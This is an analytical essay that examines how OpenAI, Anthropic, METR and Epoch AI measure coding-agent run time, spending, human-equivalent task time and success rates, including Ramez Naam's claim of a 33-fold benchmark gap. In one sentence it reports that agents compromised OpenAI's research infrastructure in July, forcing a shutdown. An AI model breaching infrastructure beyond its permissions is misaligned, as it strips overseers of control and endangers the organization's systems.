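Anthropic's turn figures track one agent at a time, so they don't measure total run time when a person uses several agents at once. OpenAI publishes a combined figure. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI post of 6 September, reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent run time, so the ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much they got done. The work they did for each human workday could have taken people well over or well under 3.1 workdays.

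### What OpenAI adds up

OpenAI adds up the run time of the research organization's coding agents, divides the total by eight hours, and compares the result with the number of days its staff worked. The ratio of 3.1 means the agents ran 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day of human work. Three agents running at once for eight hours add up to 24 agent-hours, as does one agent running for 24 hours. A researcher could therefore get close to the average without running two agents at once, but OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more at their daily peak.

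Those peak figures count both the agents that researchers start themselves and their subagents. The September post doesn't explicitly say whether the 3.1 figure does too, although eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports second-hand that it does. Counting subagents can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to check 12 files, and it starts 12 subagents that work for 20 minutes each while it waits. The request adds four hours and 20 minutes to the count if subagents are included, but only 20 minutes if they aren't.

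The ratio is also an average, so a few heavy users can account for most of it. If eight researchers out of ten run one agent-workday a day, the ninth runs eight and the tenth runs 15, the average is 3.1, but the typical researcher runs one. OpenAI's spending is similarly skewed. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth of tokens a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000, so the average was at least $940. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that, across the whole company, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent turns a day by June, or at least 7.5 agent-workdays.

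OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It doesn't explain how it treats weekends, which affects the ratio of agent time to human time. If agents run for 124 hours per researcher over a seven-day week, the ratio is 3.1 if OpenAI counts five eight-hour workdays and 2.2 if it counts seven. The count of agent hours may be too low, because the data cover most but not all of the organization's use of coding agents.

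OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of the run time agents spent waiting for programs, or how much of their work researchers threw away. Waiting could be a large part, because monitoring experiments is one of the uses that grew most between January and August. An agent that watches a 12-hour training run and spends 20 seconds checking it every ten minutes does 24 minutes of work. It adds 1.5 agent-workdays to the total if OpenAI counts the full 12 hours, but only 0.05 if OpenAI counts just the checks.

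### What an agent-workday is worth in human hours

Most people think of a workday as the work a person does in a day, so "3.1 agent-workdays" sounds like the output of three extra researchers. OpenAI makes this misreading easier by calling them agent-workdays "of effort". *The work now within reach*, its essay about what AI is worth to businesses, repeats the phrase.

Converting the figure into human work requires the speed ratio *s* on finished tasks and the useful share *u*, meaning the share of run time that went into results somebody kept:

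human hours covered per human workday = 24.8 × s × u

If agents work four times as fast as people and half of their run time is useful, they cover 49.6 human hours, or 6.2 workdays. If only a tenth is useful, they cover 9.9 hours, or about 1.2 workdays. The table gives the result in human workdays for other values, including the ratio of 8.5 measured on office-type tasks.

| Speed ratio | All running useful | Half useful | A tenth useful |
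|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 8.5 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |

An agent-workday equals a human workday only when *s* × *u* is 1, where *s* is the speed ratio and *u* is the useful fraction of the agent's run time. If the agent's speed ratio is 4, a quarter of its run time must be useful.

OpenAI published neither number for its researchers' work, and evidence from elsewhere varies widely. Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, though it can run the program. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one such task in 14 hours for $251. METR and the research group Epoch AI believe a person would need two to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that is 80 to 680 hours, which gives a speed ratio of 5.7 to 49. Those 14 hours, less than two agent-workdays, may have covered 10 to 85 human workdays. This was a successful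 run on a task with a clear goal, so it is a poor guide to an average day of research.

The share of run time that is useful is at least as uncertain. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but that figure counts tasks, not run time. If failed runs last twice as long as successful ones, only 30% of the run time goes to successful runs.

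Even when an agent's run time is useful, it may replace less human labour than the formula gives. A researcher who would have drawn two charts by hand may ask an agent for ten. The agent then does the work of drawing ten charts but saves the researcher only the time needed to draw two.

A faster model lowers the count even when researchers delegate the same amount of work. Suppose agents spend half of the 24.8 hours waiting for programs and half thinking and writing, and a new model thinks and writes 2.5 times as fast. The same work then takes 17.4 agent-hours, and the ratio falls from 3.1 to 2.2. In the formula, the speed ratio rises to offset the shorter run time, but agent-workdays alone would show a drop of almost 30%.

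### Tokens and dollars

OpenAI calculates its dollar figures by valuing the tokens that researchers' agents use at the API prices it charges outside developers. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI pays these amounts, since OpenAI uses its own models, but readers can easily mistake them for actual costs. For example, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described usage valued at $23,000 a day among top researchers as "compute bills".

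Much of the cost of an agent's work comes from rereading the earlier conversation at every step. At prices of $0.50 per million tokens for text the model has already processed and $30 per million for new output, the median step in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected would cost about six cents for rereading and less than one cent for writing. If the scaffold condensed the conversation to half its length, the step would cost 45% less, although the agent would take the same action with the same freedom.

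Token prices and model choice can change the total just as easily. If OpenAI halved its list prices, the median researcher's $600 a day would become $300. Some models also use far more tokens than others for the same job, as Christie's records suggest. A researcher who switches to a model that costs twice as much per token and uses 2.5 times as many tokens goes from $600 a day to $3,000 without delegating any more work.

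The actual rise at OpenAI was of a similar size. Median spending was about $150 a day in June and July and roughly $600 by late August, as the programmer Simon Willison read OpenAI's chart, and The Rundown AI reports $2,400 for October. The rise from August to October is two doublings, which fits the monthly rate in Emberson's analysis of the same kind of spending data for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

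Run time grew more slowly than spending. Average run time rose about 84%, from 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher per day in mid-August to 5.7 in October, while the median spend quadrupled. If spending and run time had the same spread across researchers in both months, each agent-hour used about 2.2 times as many dollars' worth of tokens in October as in August. More expensive models, longer conversations or less waiting could each explain this. The comparison is rough because it uses a median for spending and an average for run time, but it suggests that much of the increase in spending didn't come from longer run time.

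Willison wondered what caused the jump in late July, and OpenAI's post doesn't explain it. Security work may have contributed. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and teams had to rebuild their workflows under new restrictions. Researchers may have used agents for the rebuilding, which would make August an unusual month.

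Output tokens alone have the same weakness as dollars. OpenAI reports that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 13 times higher in its legal department. Researchers had clearly taken up agents on a large scale, since a change in wordiness is unlikely to explain a factor of 56. But the increase doesn't mean that they gave agents 56 times as much independence.

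OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), compares agent usage with human labour costs. The result depends on what a researcher costs. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, and October's median usage of $2,400 is twice that. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and works 230 days, a day costs about $4,300, and the same usage is a little over half of that. A cut in token prices would lower both ratios even if the agents did the same work.

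OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends a better measure for businesses, the full cost of the work divided by the number of tasks that meet the required standard. The full cost includes employees' time, review, retries and rework. Suppose a researcher uses $600 of tokens in a day, spends two hours supervising at $150 an hour, and gets six usable results. The full cost is $900, or $150 per result. A cheaper model might use $200 of tokens but need three hours of supervision and produce three usable results. Its full cost is $650, or about $217 per result. The September post doesn't give the number of usable results, so readers can't do this calculation for OpenAI's researchers.

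### The figure as a sign of delegation

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers hand over more work than they used to. A researcher could in principle watch everything their agents do as it happens if the agents run for less than one hour per hour of human work, but not if they run for longer. At 24.8 agent-hours a day, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes. At October's 45.6 agent-hours, that falls to ten and a half minutes, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI.

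OpenAI also reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and it doesn't know of another human-run channel that the questions moved to. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. These changes suggest that agents now do work that colleagues used to do, which run time alone doesn't measure.

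However, researchers may be delegating only certain kinds of work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens between January and August. Token counts can understate planning, because a decision about which experiment to run may fit in a paragraph while its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

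### The figure as a measure of activity

An agent's run time counts toward the total whether the agent succeeds or fails. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of four agents that run for about 25 hours in total. They might produce five useful experiments, or three useful ones and two dead ends, or spend much of the time retrying failures, and the run time would be the same.

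OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures might suggest, because tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' effort and because experiments need computing power. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot since 2025. It considers the amount of code its teams write easy to count but hard to interpret. Run time is an even less direct measure of finished work, since an agent can run for hours without writing any code that a person keeps.

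Tasks that agents can't do may limit progress severely. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and running experiments, and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting results. If agents make the first half ten times as fast and leave the second unchanged, the week's work takes 55% of the original time. The researcher then works about 1.8 times as fast, no matter how many hours the agents ran.

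Two estimates come closer to measuring output. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. If respondents meant that the smaller team would get as much done, each remaining person would do about 1.7 times as much. At Anthropic, METR found that models' scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The first estimate is based on opinion and the second on evidence without a controlled experiment, but both are far below the growth in OpenAI's run time per researcher, which had risen elevenfold by October.

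## Estimating how long an agent's finished work would take a person

Converting agent run time into human hours requires the human task time for the same work, but companies rarely pay a person to redo a job an agent has finished. Researchers therefore show a language model the finished work or the session transcript and ask how long a skilled person would have needed without AI. The answer is in the same unit as METR's time horizon, although METR timed people on most of its original tasks. These estimates rank tasks fairly well and can reveal a trend, but a single estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, usually because it is too high.

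### Epoch AI's analysis of the Codex repository

The code of OpenAI's Codex program is public, so outsiders can see every change to it. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the program between April 2025 and June 2026. The changes came from about 500 accounts, and Epoch AI focused on 41 core contributors with permission to edit the repository.

Epoch gave three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each change's title, description, line counts and notes, along with a sample of the code. It asked them how many hours one experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to produce exactly that change, alone and without AI tools. The estimate covers design, writing, testing and debugging, but not meetings or waiting for reviews. Epoch took the median of the three answers, split the hours evenly over the days on which the author saved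 work on the change, then added up the hours for each contributor-day, meaning one contributor's work on one day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
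| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so on those days either AI did much of the work or the estimates were too high. Epoch's summary compares 2% in spring 2025 with 8% a year later, but the 2% is only two days out of 101. The rise from three days out of 422 in the summer of 2025 to about 69 out of 844 is better evidence of an increase. Epoch calculated its 90% interval for the 8%, 6.8% to 9.9%, as if every contributor-day were independent, but the same 41 people supplied all of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

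The three models put the changes in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. They agreed less about the hours, and on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also re-estimated 20 random changes with more thinking time. The median estimate moved by about 10%, and only one change crossed into a different time band, when its estimate rose from 5.5 hours to 6. Adding the full code and tools for reading files made no further difference to the median. These checks show that the method gives stable answers, but none of them compares an answer with a person's recorded time.

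A twofold error in the estimates would change the main result substantially. If every estimate were twice the true time, the 8.2% of days in spring 2026 estimated at 24 hours or more of work would have had at least 12 hours rather than 24. If every estimate were half the true time, 25.1% of days would have had at least 24 hours.

Adding up the hours by day causes two more problems. First, overestimates of small changes accumulate. If a contributor merges ten changes in a day that would each take a person 75 minutes, and the models estimate 150 minutes for each, the day counts as 25 hours instead of 12.5. Second, the total depends on how people save their work. A 30-hour change passes the 24-hour mark if its author saved it all on one day, but adds only ten hours to each day if the author saved it in equal parts over three days.

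The rising trend is more reliable than any one percentage, because a constant error would affect every quarter equally. The trend would be less reliable if agents now write longer code for the same job and the models overestimate the difficulty of longer code. The repository also doesn't show how long the agents ran, so Epoch's hour estimates can't be used to calculate a speed ratio.

### Comparing the estimates with real times

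The most direct test is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI and that its help cut the time by 80%. Both numbers are a model's guesses, and the 80% refers to the user's time, not Claude's run time, so it doesn't mean that Claude works five times as fast as a person.

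Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software jobs from open-source projects whose developers had estimated the work in advance and then recorded the hours. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between estimated and recorded times was 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21%. The developers had an advantage because they knew the code, while Claude saw only a title and a description. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's correlation only to 0.48.

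Claude also overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, and it overestimated more often overall. A correlation stays the same if every estimate doubles, so it can't reveal a constant error. Anthropic's finding that differently worded prompts gave strongly correlated estimates (0.89 to 0.93) therefore doesn't show that the hours are right.

The method Epoch borrowed comes from METR (2026), a February study of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions. It covers 5,305 transcripts from January 2026. One model condensed each transcript, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the successful part of the work. METR compared the results with 34 estimates by people, 26 of them by staff judging their own sessions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were higher. The correlation was 0.83, but this isn't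 comparable with Anthropic's 0.46, because METR checked model estimates against human estimates, while Anthropic checked them against recorded hours.

People's guesses about task time are a weak standard. In METR's randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed AI had made them faster. In a May survey report, METR (2026) said the developers in that trial had overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points.

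OpenAI used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate how long Codex users' requests would take a person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports these estimates for a random 0.1% of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users made at least one request that the model estimated at an hour or more of human work, and by May 2026 the share was 70.2%. The share with a request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI checked the model on 1,000 programming-contest problems and found that its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The model's times were generally longer, which is partly to be expected because the comparison was with the fastest solvers.

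These shares describe what people asked for, whether or not Codex succeeded. They also rise when people send more requests. Suppose 1% of all requests are for eight-hour tasks. A user who sends two requests a month then has a 2% chance of making at least one, and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance. More requests alone could therefore explain the whole rise from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The paper also reports run times (the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of Codex turns on 11 June) but doesn't match them with human time for each turn, so readers can't compute a speed ratio from it.

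*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found the same two faults in newer models. On software repairs that people had sorted by length, the estimates of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were too close together to separate the longer tasks. On security challenges, the models ranked the tasks correctly but consistently overestimated how long they took, compared with the recorded time of the first successful solver.

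Their own method infers each task's difficulty from which AI models solved it, rather than asking a model for a time, and then converts difficulty into minutes using METR's human times. For 92.3% of the security challenges, the result was between half and twice the recorded time. But the method left out challenges that no model had solved. It also needs many models to attempt the same task, so it can't estimate how long a person would need for ordinary work that one agent did once.

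### What biases the estimates

Agents finish some work that no person would otherwise have done. According to Anthropic, its staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. In METR's transcript study, one staff member would not have done three and a half of eight merged changes without AI, and those changes made up about 47% of the estimated human time. Engineers surveyed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) gave examples such as working in unfamiliar code and finishing jobs they would have put off.

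This makes human task time a poor measure of what AI saved, even though a person would still need those hours to do the work. METR's (2026) note on task substitution gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI cuts a code change to one hour. The engineer used to finish 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day, and now finishes 4 of each. Without AI, the new output would take 4 + 20 = 24 hours, three times as long as the engineer worked. Using a formula in which the engineer values a balance of both kinds of output, METR calculates that the new output is worth only about 2.2 times as much as the old. Epoch's method, which covers only merged code changes, would give 20 hours for this eight-hour day.

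A finished change can also show little of the work that went into it. If an engineer searches for two days and then repairs a fault by changing one line, a model that sees only that line may guess half an hour. Epoch prompted the models to allow for debugging, but they had no record of how much there was. This biases estimates of human time downward, most strongly when finding the answer is harder than writing it down.

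The visible size of the work probably biases estimates in the other direction. For one METR staff member, the lines of code committed each day accounted for about 46% of the variation in estimated human time. Size is a fair clue to effort, but an agent can write 500 lines where an engineer would write 100. Epoch told its models to judge difficulty, not length, but if length still biased all three, their close agreement wouldn't reveal it.

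An outside estimator also lacks context. METR's staff usually work in their specialties, so they would finish sooner than the general "experienced engineer" in the prompt. When several of them estimated how much Claude Code had sped up their day's work, every estimate was lower than the model's. The estimator can also miss work, such as a conversation in which colleagues agreed what to build.

Failures are the easiest thing to leave out of these estimates. Epoch counts only merged changes, and METR counts rejected work as zero human minutes, which is correct as long as the time spent on it stays in the calculation. But METR found that its model tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining. Suppose an agent runs ten 30-minute sessions and six of them each produce work that would take a person two hours, for a speed ratio of 2.4. If the model counted two of the failures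 as successes, the ratio would rise to 3.2. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes.

### How an error in human time changes the speed ratio

Any error in the estimated human time changes the speed ratio by the same factor. If an agent runs for 90 minutes on work that a model estimates would take a person six hours, the estimated ratio is 4. If the work would really take a person three hours, the true ratio is 2, and if it would take 12 hours, the true ratio is 8. Errors of this size are enough to change whether Anthropic's 42-minute turns match METR's five-hour time horizon, which they do only if the ratio is about 7.

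Compressed estimates make the ratio appear to depend on the length of the task, which is worse than a uniform shift. The hypothetical agent below is always four times as fast as a person, but the model's estimates are too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

| True human time | Estimated human time | Agent run time | True speed ratio | Estimated speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 4 | 8 |
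| 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the estimates would conclude that agents lose their advantage on long tasks, although nothing about the agent has changed.

### The time people spend on the agent's work

Even an exact speed ratio doesn't tell a user how much time an agent saves, because, as METR notes, the person's own time on the task counts too. Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person spends *c* minutes on prompting, waiting and checking. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with the agent is then c + (1 − p) × h, and

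speed-up = h / (c + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose a task would take a person four hours and is at the agent's 50% time horizon, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. The person writes instructions for 10 minutes, waits 30 minutes while the agent runs, and checks the result for 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand, so the expected time is 55 + 0.5 × 240 = 175 minutes. The speed-up is only 1.4, although the agent works eight times as fast as a person. With an 80% success rate, the speed-up would be 2.3. Even if prompting, waiting and checking took no time, the speed-up at the 50% time horizon couldn't exceed 2, because the person would still do half of the tasks by hand.

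Repairing a failed attempt is often quicker than starting again. If the person can do it in two hours, the expected time drops to 115 minutes and the speed-up rises to 2.1. Doing other work while the agent runs saves another 30 minutes. The repair time and the time saved by doing other work both depend on the person and the job, and benchmarks don't measure them.

Logs measure human time only roughly. METR's transcript study counted each 10-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted it once even if several sessions were active. The study records 10 minutes for a one-line request whether the person then walks away or reads code for half an hour. One request to evaluate 23 software tools took two messages, and the model estimated it at 785 minutes of human work. The study calculated that this was 196 times faster than working without AI, which implies about four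 minutes of the person's time. Those four minutes would not include any reading the person did later.

Checking an agent's work can be a large part of the effort of using it. In the survey of engineers, 21% described the effort of prompting, managing context and steering, and 18% described the effort of verifying the output, which sometimes took more time than the AI saved. The survey's question about hours saved also left out the time people spent on AI-generated material from their colleagues.

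### What a paired record would contain

Converting an agent's run time into human time for one task would require a record of a person's timed attempt, the agent's run time, all the agent's attempts and the minutes people spent on its work. The run time should come from a clock outside the agent, since Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents' forecasts of their own run times were mostly too high. The table shows such a record for an invented task.

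| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Three engineers working without AI | 150, 240 and 384 minutes (geometric mean 240) |
| A model's estimate of human time | 400 minutes |
| Agent's first attempt | failed after 50 minutes |
| Agent's second attempt | succeeded after 30 minutes |
| Human time on the agent's work | 10 minutes of instructions, 35 of checking, 15 of repairs |

The successful attempt alone gives a speed ratio of 240 / 30, or 8. Using the model's estimate instead of the timed baseline would raise it to 13.3. With the timed baseline, counting both attempts lowers the ratio from 8 to 3. The person gave the job 60 minutes of attention instead of 240. If they did nothing else while the agent ran, the whole job took 140 minutes, a speed-up of 1.7.

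Parts of such a record exist. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) has run times, interventions and outcomes for 7,581 changes proposed by GitHub's programming agent, 58% of which had no human intervention. Among merged changes where people intervened, the agent's median total run time was about twice that of its first pass. The study doesn't include human task times for the same changes, so we can't calculate a speed ratio from it.

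The human baseline is the most expensive entry, and it is becoming harder to get. In February, METR (2026) reported growing selection effects in its comparisons of work with and without AI, mainly because developers now expect AI to help them more. Some developers also said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents.

However, researchers could time people on only a random sample of tasks and use the results to correct the model's estimates for the rest. If a single estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the errors are independent, timing 50 tasks would be enough to estimate the average error to within about 30%, or somewhat less precisely once variation between people is included. At three hours a task, one attempt at each would take 150 hours of engineers' time. The sample would have to include both long and short tasks, because a single correction factor can't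 undo compression.

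## OpenAI's success rates by human time and the claimed 33-fold gap

OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for the tasks its researchers give to agents, so its records of real use are in the same unit as METR's time horizon. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. In November, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents at OpenAI and Google fall short of what benchmarks suggest by factors of 33 to 177. Both measures are in human hours, so the agents' speed can't explain the gap. Much of it comes from extrapolation. At 50% success, METR's measured time horizon of 27 hours is roughly 7 to 14 times what OpenAI's figures imply, and differences in tasks and scoring could explain part of that.

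### How OpenAI counts a success

For its September post, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorted tasks by estimated human time, a stand-in for difficulty. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July. Over the previous six months, though, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

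OpenAI's November follow-up gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the rates may not match those in the September charts. If OpenAI still excludes uncertain outcomes, the 46% covers only tasks with a clear result. For example, agents might have completed 32 of every 100 tasks, failed 38 and had uncertain results on 30. The success rate across all tasks would then be 32% if all the uncertain tasks failed and 62% if they all succeeded. The September post doesn't give the share of uncertain tasks.

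The rule against interventions also lowers the rates. If half of all successes needed some help, agents with occasional help would have completed about 70% of October's four-to-eight-hour tasks, twice the 35% they completed alone. The 70% is probably too high, since better agents are likely to need help less often.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the rise since March. The effect could be large, because success varies greatly by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). If a team gave agents only these two kinds of work and increased monitoring from 20% to 60% of the tasks,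 the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents.

The bias can also make an agent's success rate understate its improvement, because people who see it succeed may give it harder jobs. According to OpenAI's September post, researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks as time went on. Sorting tasks by human time controls for length, but two three-hour tasks can still differ in how clear the goal is and how easily the agent can check its work.

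### The time horizons these rates imply

METR's formula can turn the two bands into approximate time horizons. The calculation below assumes that every task in a band is as long as the band's geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. This gives two points, which determine the curve exactly.

| Time horizon from the fitted curve | March 2026 | October 2026 |
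|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% time horizon hardly grew, because success on the longer tasks improved so much that the curve of success rate against human time became flatter.

The 80% figures are much less certain because both are far shorter than the shortest task in either band. The published percentages are whole numbers, and rounding alone could put October's 80% time horizon between 12 and 21 minutes. The 50% time horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. It depends more on where the tasks fall within their bands than on rounding. It would be about 1.6 hours if most tasks were near the short end and about 3.1 hours if most were near the long end.

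OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curve predicts that agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks without help. The two are consistent because OpenAI's definition includes human direction and doesn't set a success rate, so the announcement doesn't mean that agents usually finish such tasks alone.

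### Naam's argument

Naam compares the companies' internal figures with time horizons derived from METR's data and with the *AI 2027* scenario. Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. All the comparisons are at 80% success, and the table shows how many times longer each estimate is than the company's internal time horizon.

| Estimate | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
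|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated from METR's data for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Reconstructed frontier of 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes from the two bands. Dividing by 177 gives about nine minutes for Google.

These comparisons have several strengths. They use the same unit on both sides, unlike the comparison between Claude Code's 42-minute turns and METR's five hours. The agents did work that their users needed, and those users were among the most experienced in the world. The first row also compares each company's model with a benchmark estimate for that same model. An 80% success rate is closer than 50% to what people need before they hand over a job without checking every step. Naam also argues that benchmarks need tasks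 that a program can score, which favours clear-cut problems over messier real work. The gap is also growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

Naam argues that forecasters had to work without data from real use and should revise their forecasts now that some exists, but doesn't accuse them of bad faith. Naam had already expressed scepticism that AI will rapidly improve itself in a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

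An addendum to the November article discusses the objections that the index Naam uses to extrapolate METR's results may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible.

### Extrapolating through the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR hasn't published an 80% time horizon for every model that OpenAI and Google use internally, so Naam relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores 126.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scores 130. An analyst fits a line to the models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon, then uses it to estimate a time horizon for any model with an ECI score.

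Converting ECI scores to time horizons magnifies errors, because time horizons grow exponentially as ECI scores rise. As a hypothetical example, if the fitted line doubled the time horizon with every three points of ECI, Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, 120.8 to 130.1, would cover about an eightfold difference in time horizon. Scores for newer models may be more precise, but the line is least reliable for those models, because METR's old suite had too few long tasks to measure them well.

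Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, that each extra ECI point has recently sped up software research by a larger factor than before. If ECI's relationship with research speed isn't stable, its relationship with time horizons may not be either.

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, whereas Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% time horizon. In METR's earlier results, GPT-5's 80% time horizon was about a fifth of its 50% time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's was about an eleventh. At those ratios, a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 to 5 hours. Naam's reconstructed frontier is 5 to 11 times higher, although it describes a date 11 weeks before METR's update.

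This is the most important weakness in the 133-fold figure. If the time horizon is 2.5 to 5 hours instead of 26.7, it is about 13 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 33-fold estimate for the same model also looks high. If Naam used the same 12 minutes for that comparison, the extrapolated time horizon is 6.6 hours, longer than the 80% time horizon that METR's data suggest for the best public model. Newer models might be more consistent than GPT-5 or Opus 4.5, with an 80% time horizon closer to the 50% one, which would make the extrapolation less far off.

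The 133-fold figure also compares different models. It is four times the 33-fold figure for OpenAI, presumably because the frontier includes stronger models than the one OpenAI's staff were using. At METR's reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of four is about seven months of progress.

The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use ECI, so objections to the index don't apply to it. But the scenario's forecast already exceeded METR's measurements. In a discussion of GPT-5's results on tdo's thread, a commenter read the scenario's 80% time horizon for the end of 2025 as four hours. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by then was about half an hour, an eighth of that. Part of the 111-fold gap may therefore be the difference between a forecast and a benchmark, not between a benchmark and real work.

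Extrapolating METR's trend directly has worked better. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR reported 27 hours in November.

### How the success rate changes the gap

Moving from 80% to 50% raises the time horizons on both sides, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the ratio between them. Suppose the benchmark curve has slope β₁ and the curve for real use has slope β₂, in METR's formula. If the ratio between their time horizons is R at 50% success, the ratio at a success rate *q* is

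R(q) = R × 2^[ln(q / (1 − q)) × (1/β₂ − 1/β₁)]

If the slopes are equal, the bracket is zero and the ratio is the same at every success rate. If success declines more gradually with task length in real use than on the benchmark, β₂ is smaller than β₁ and the gap is wider at 80% than at 50%.

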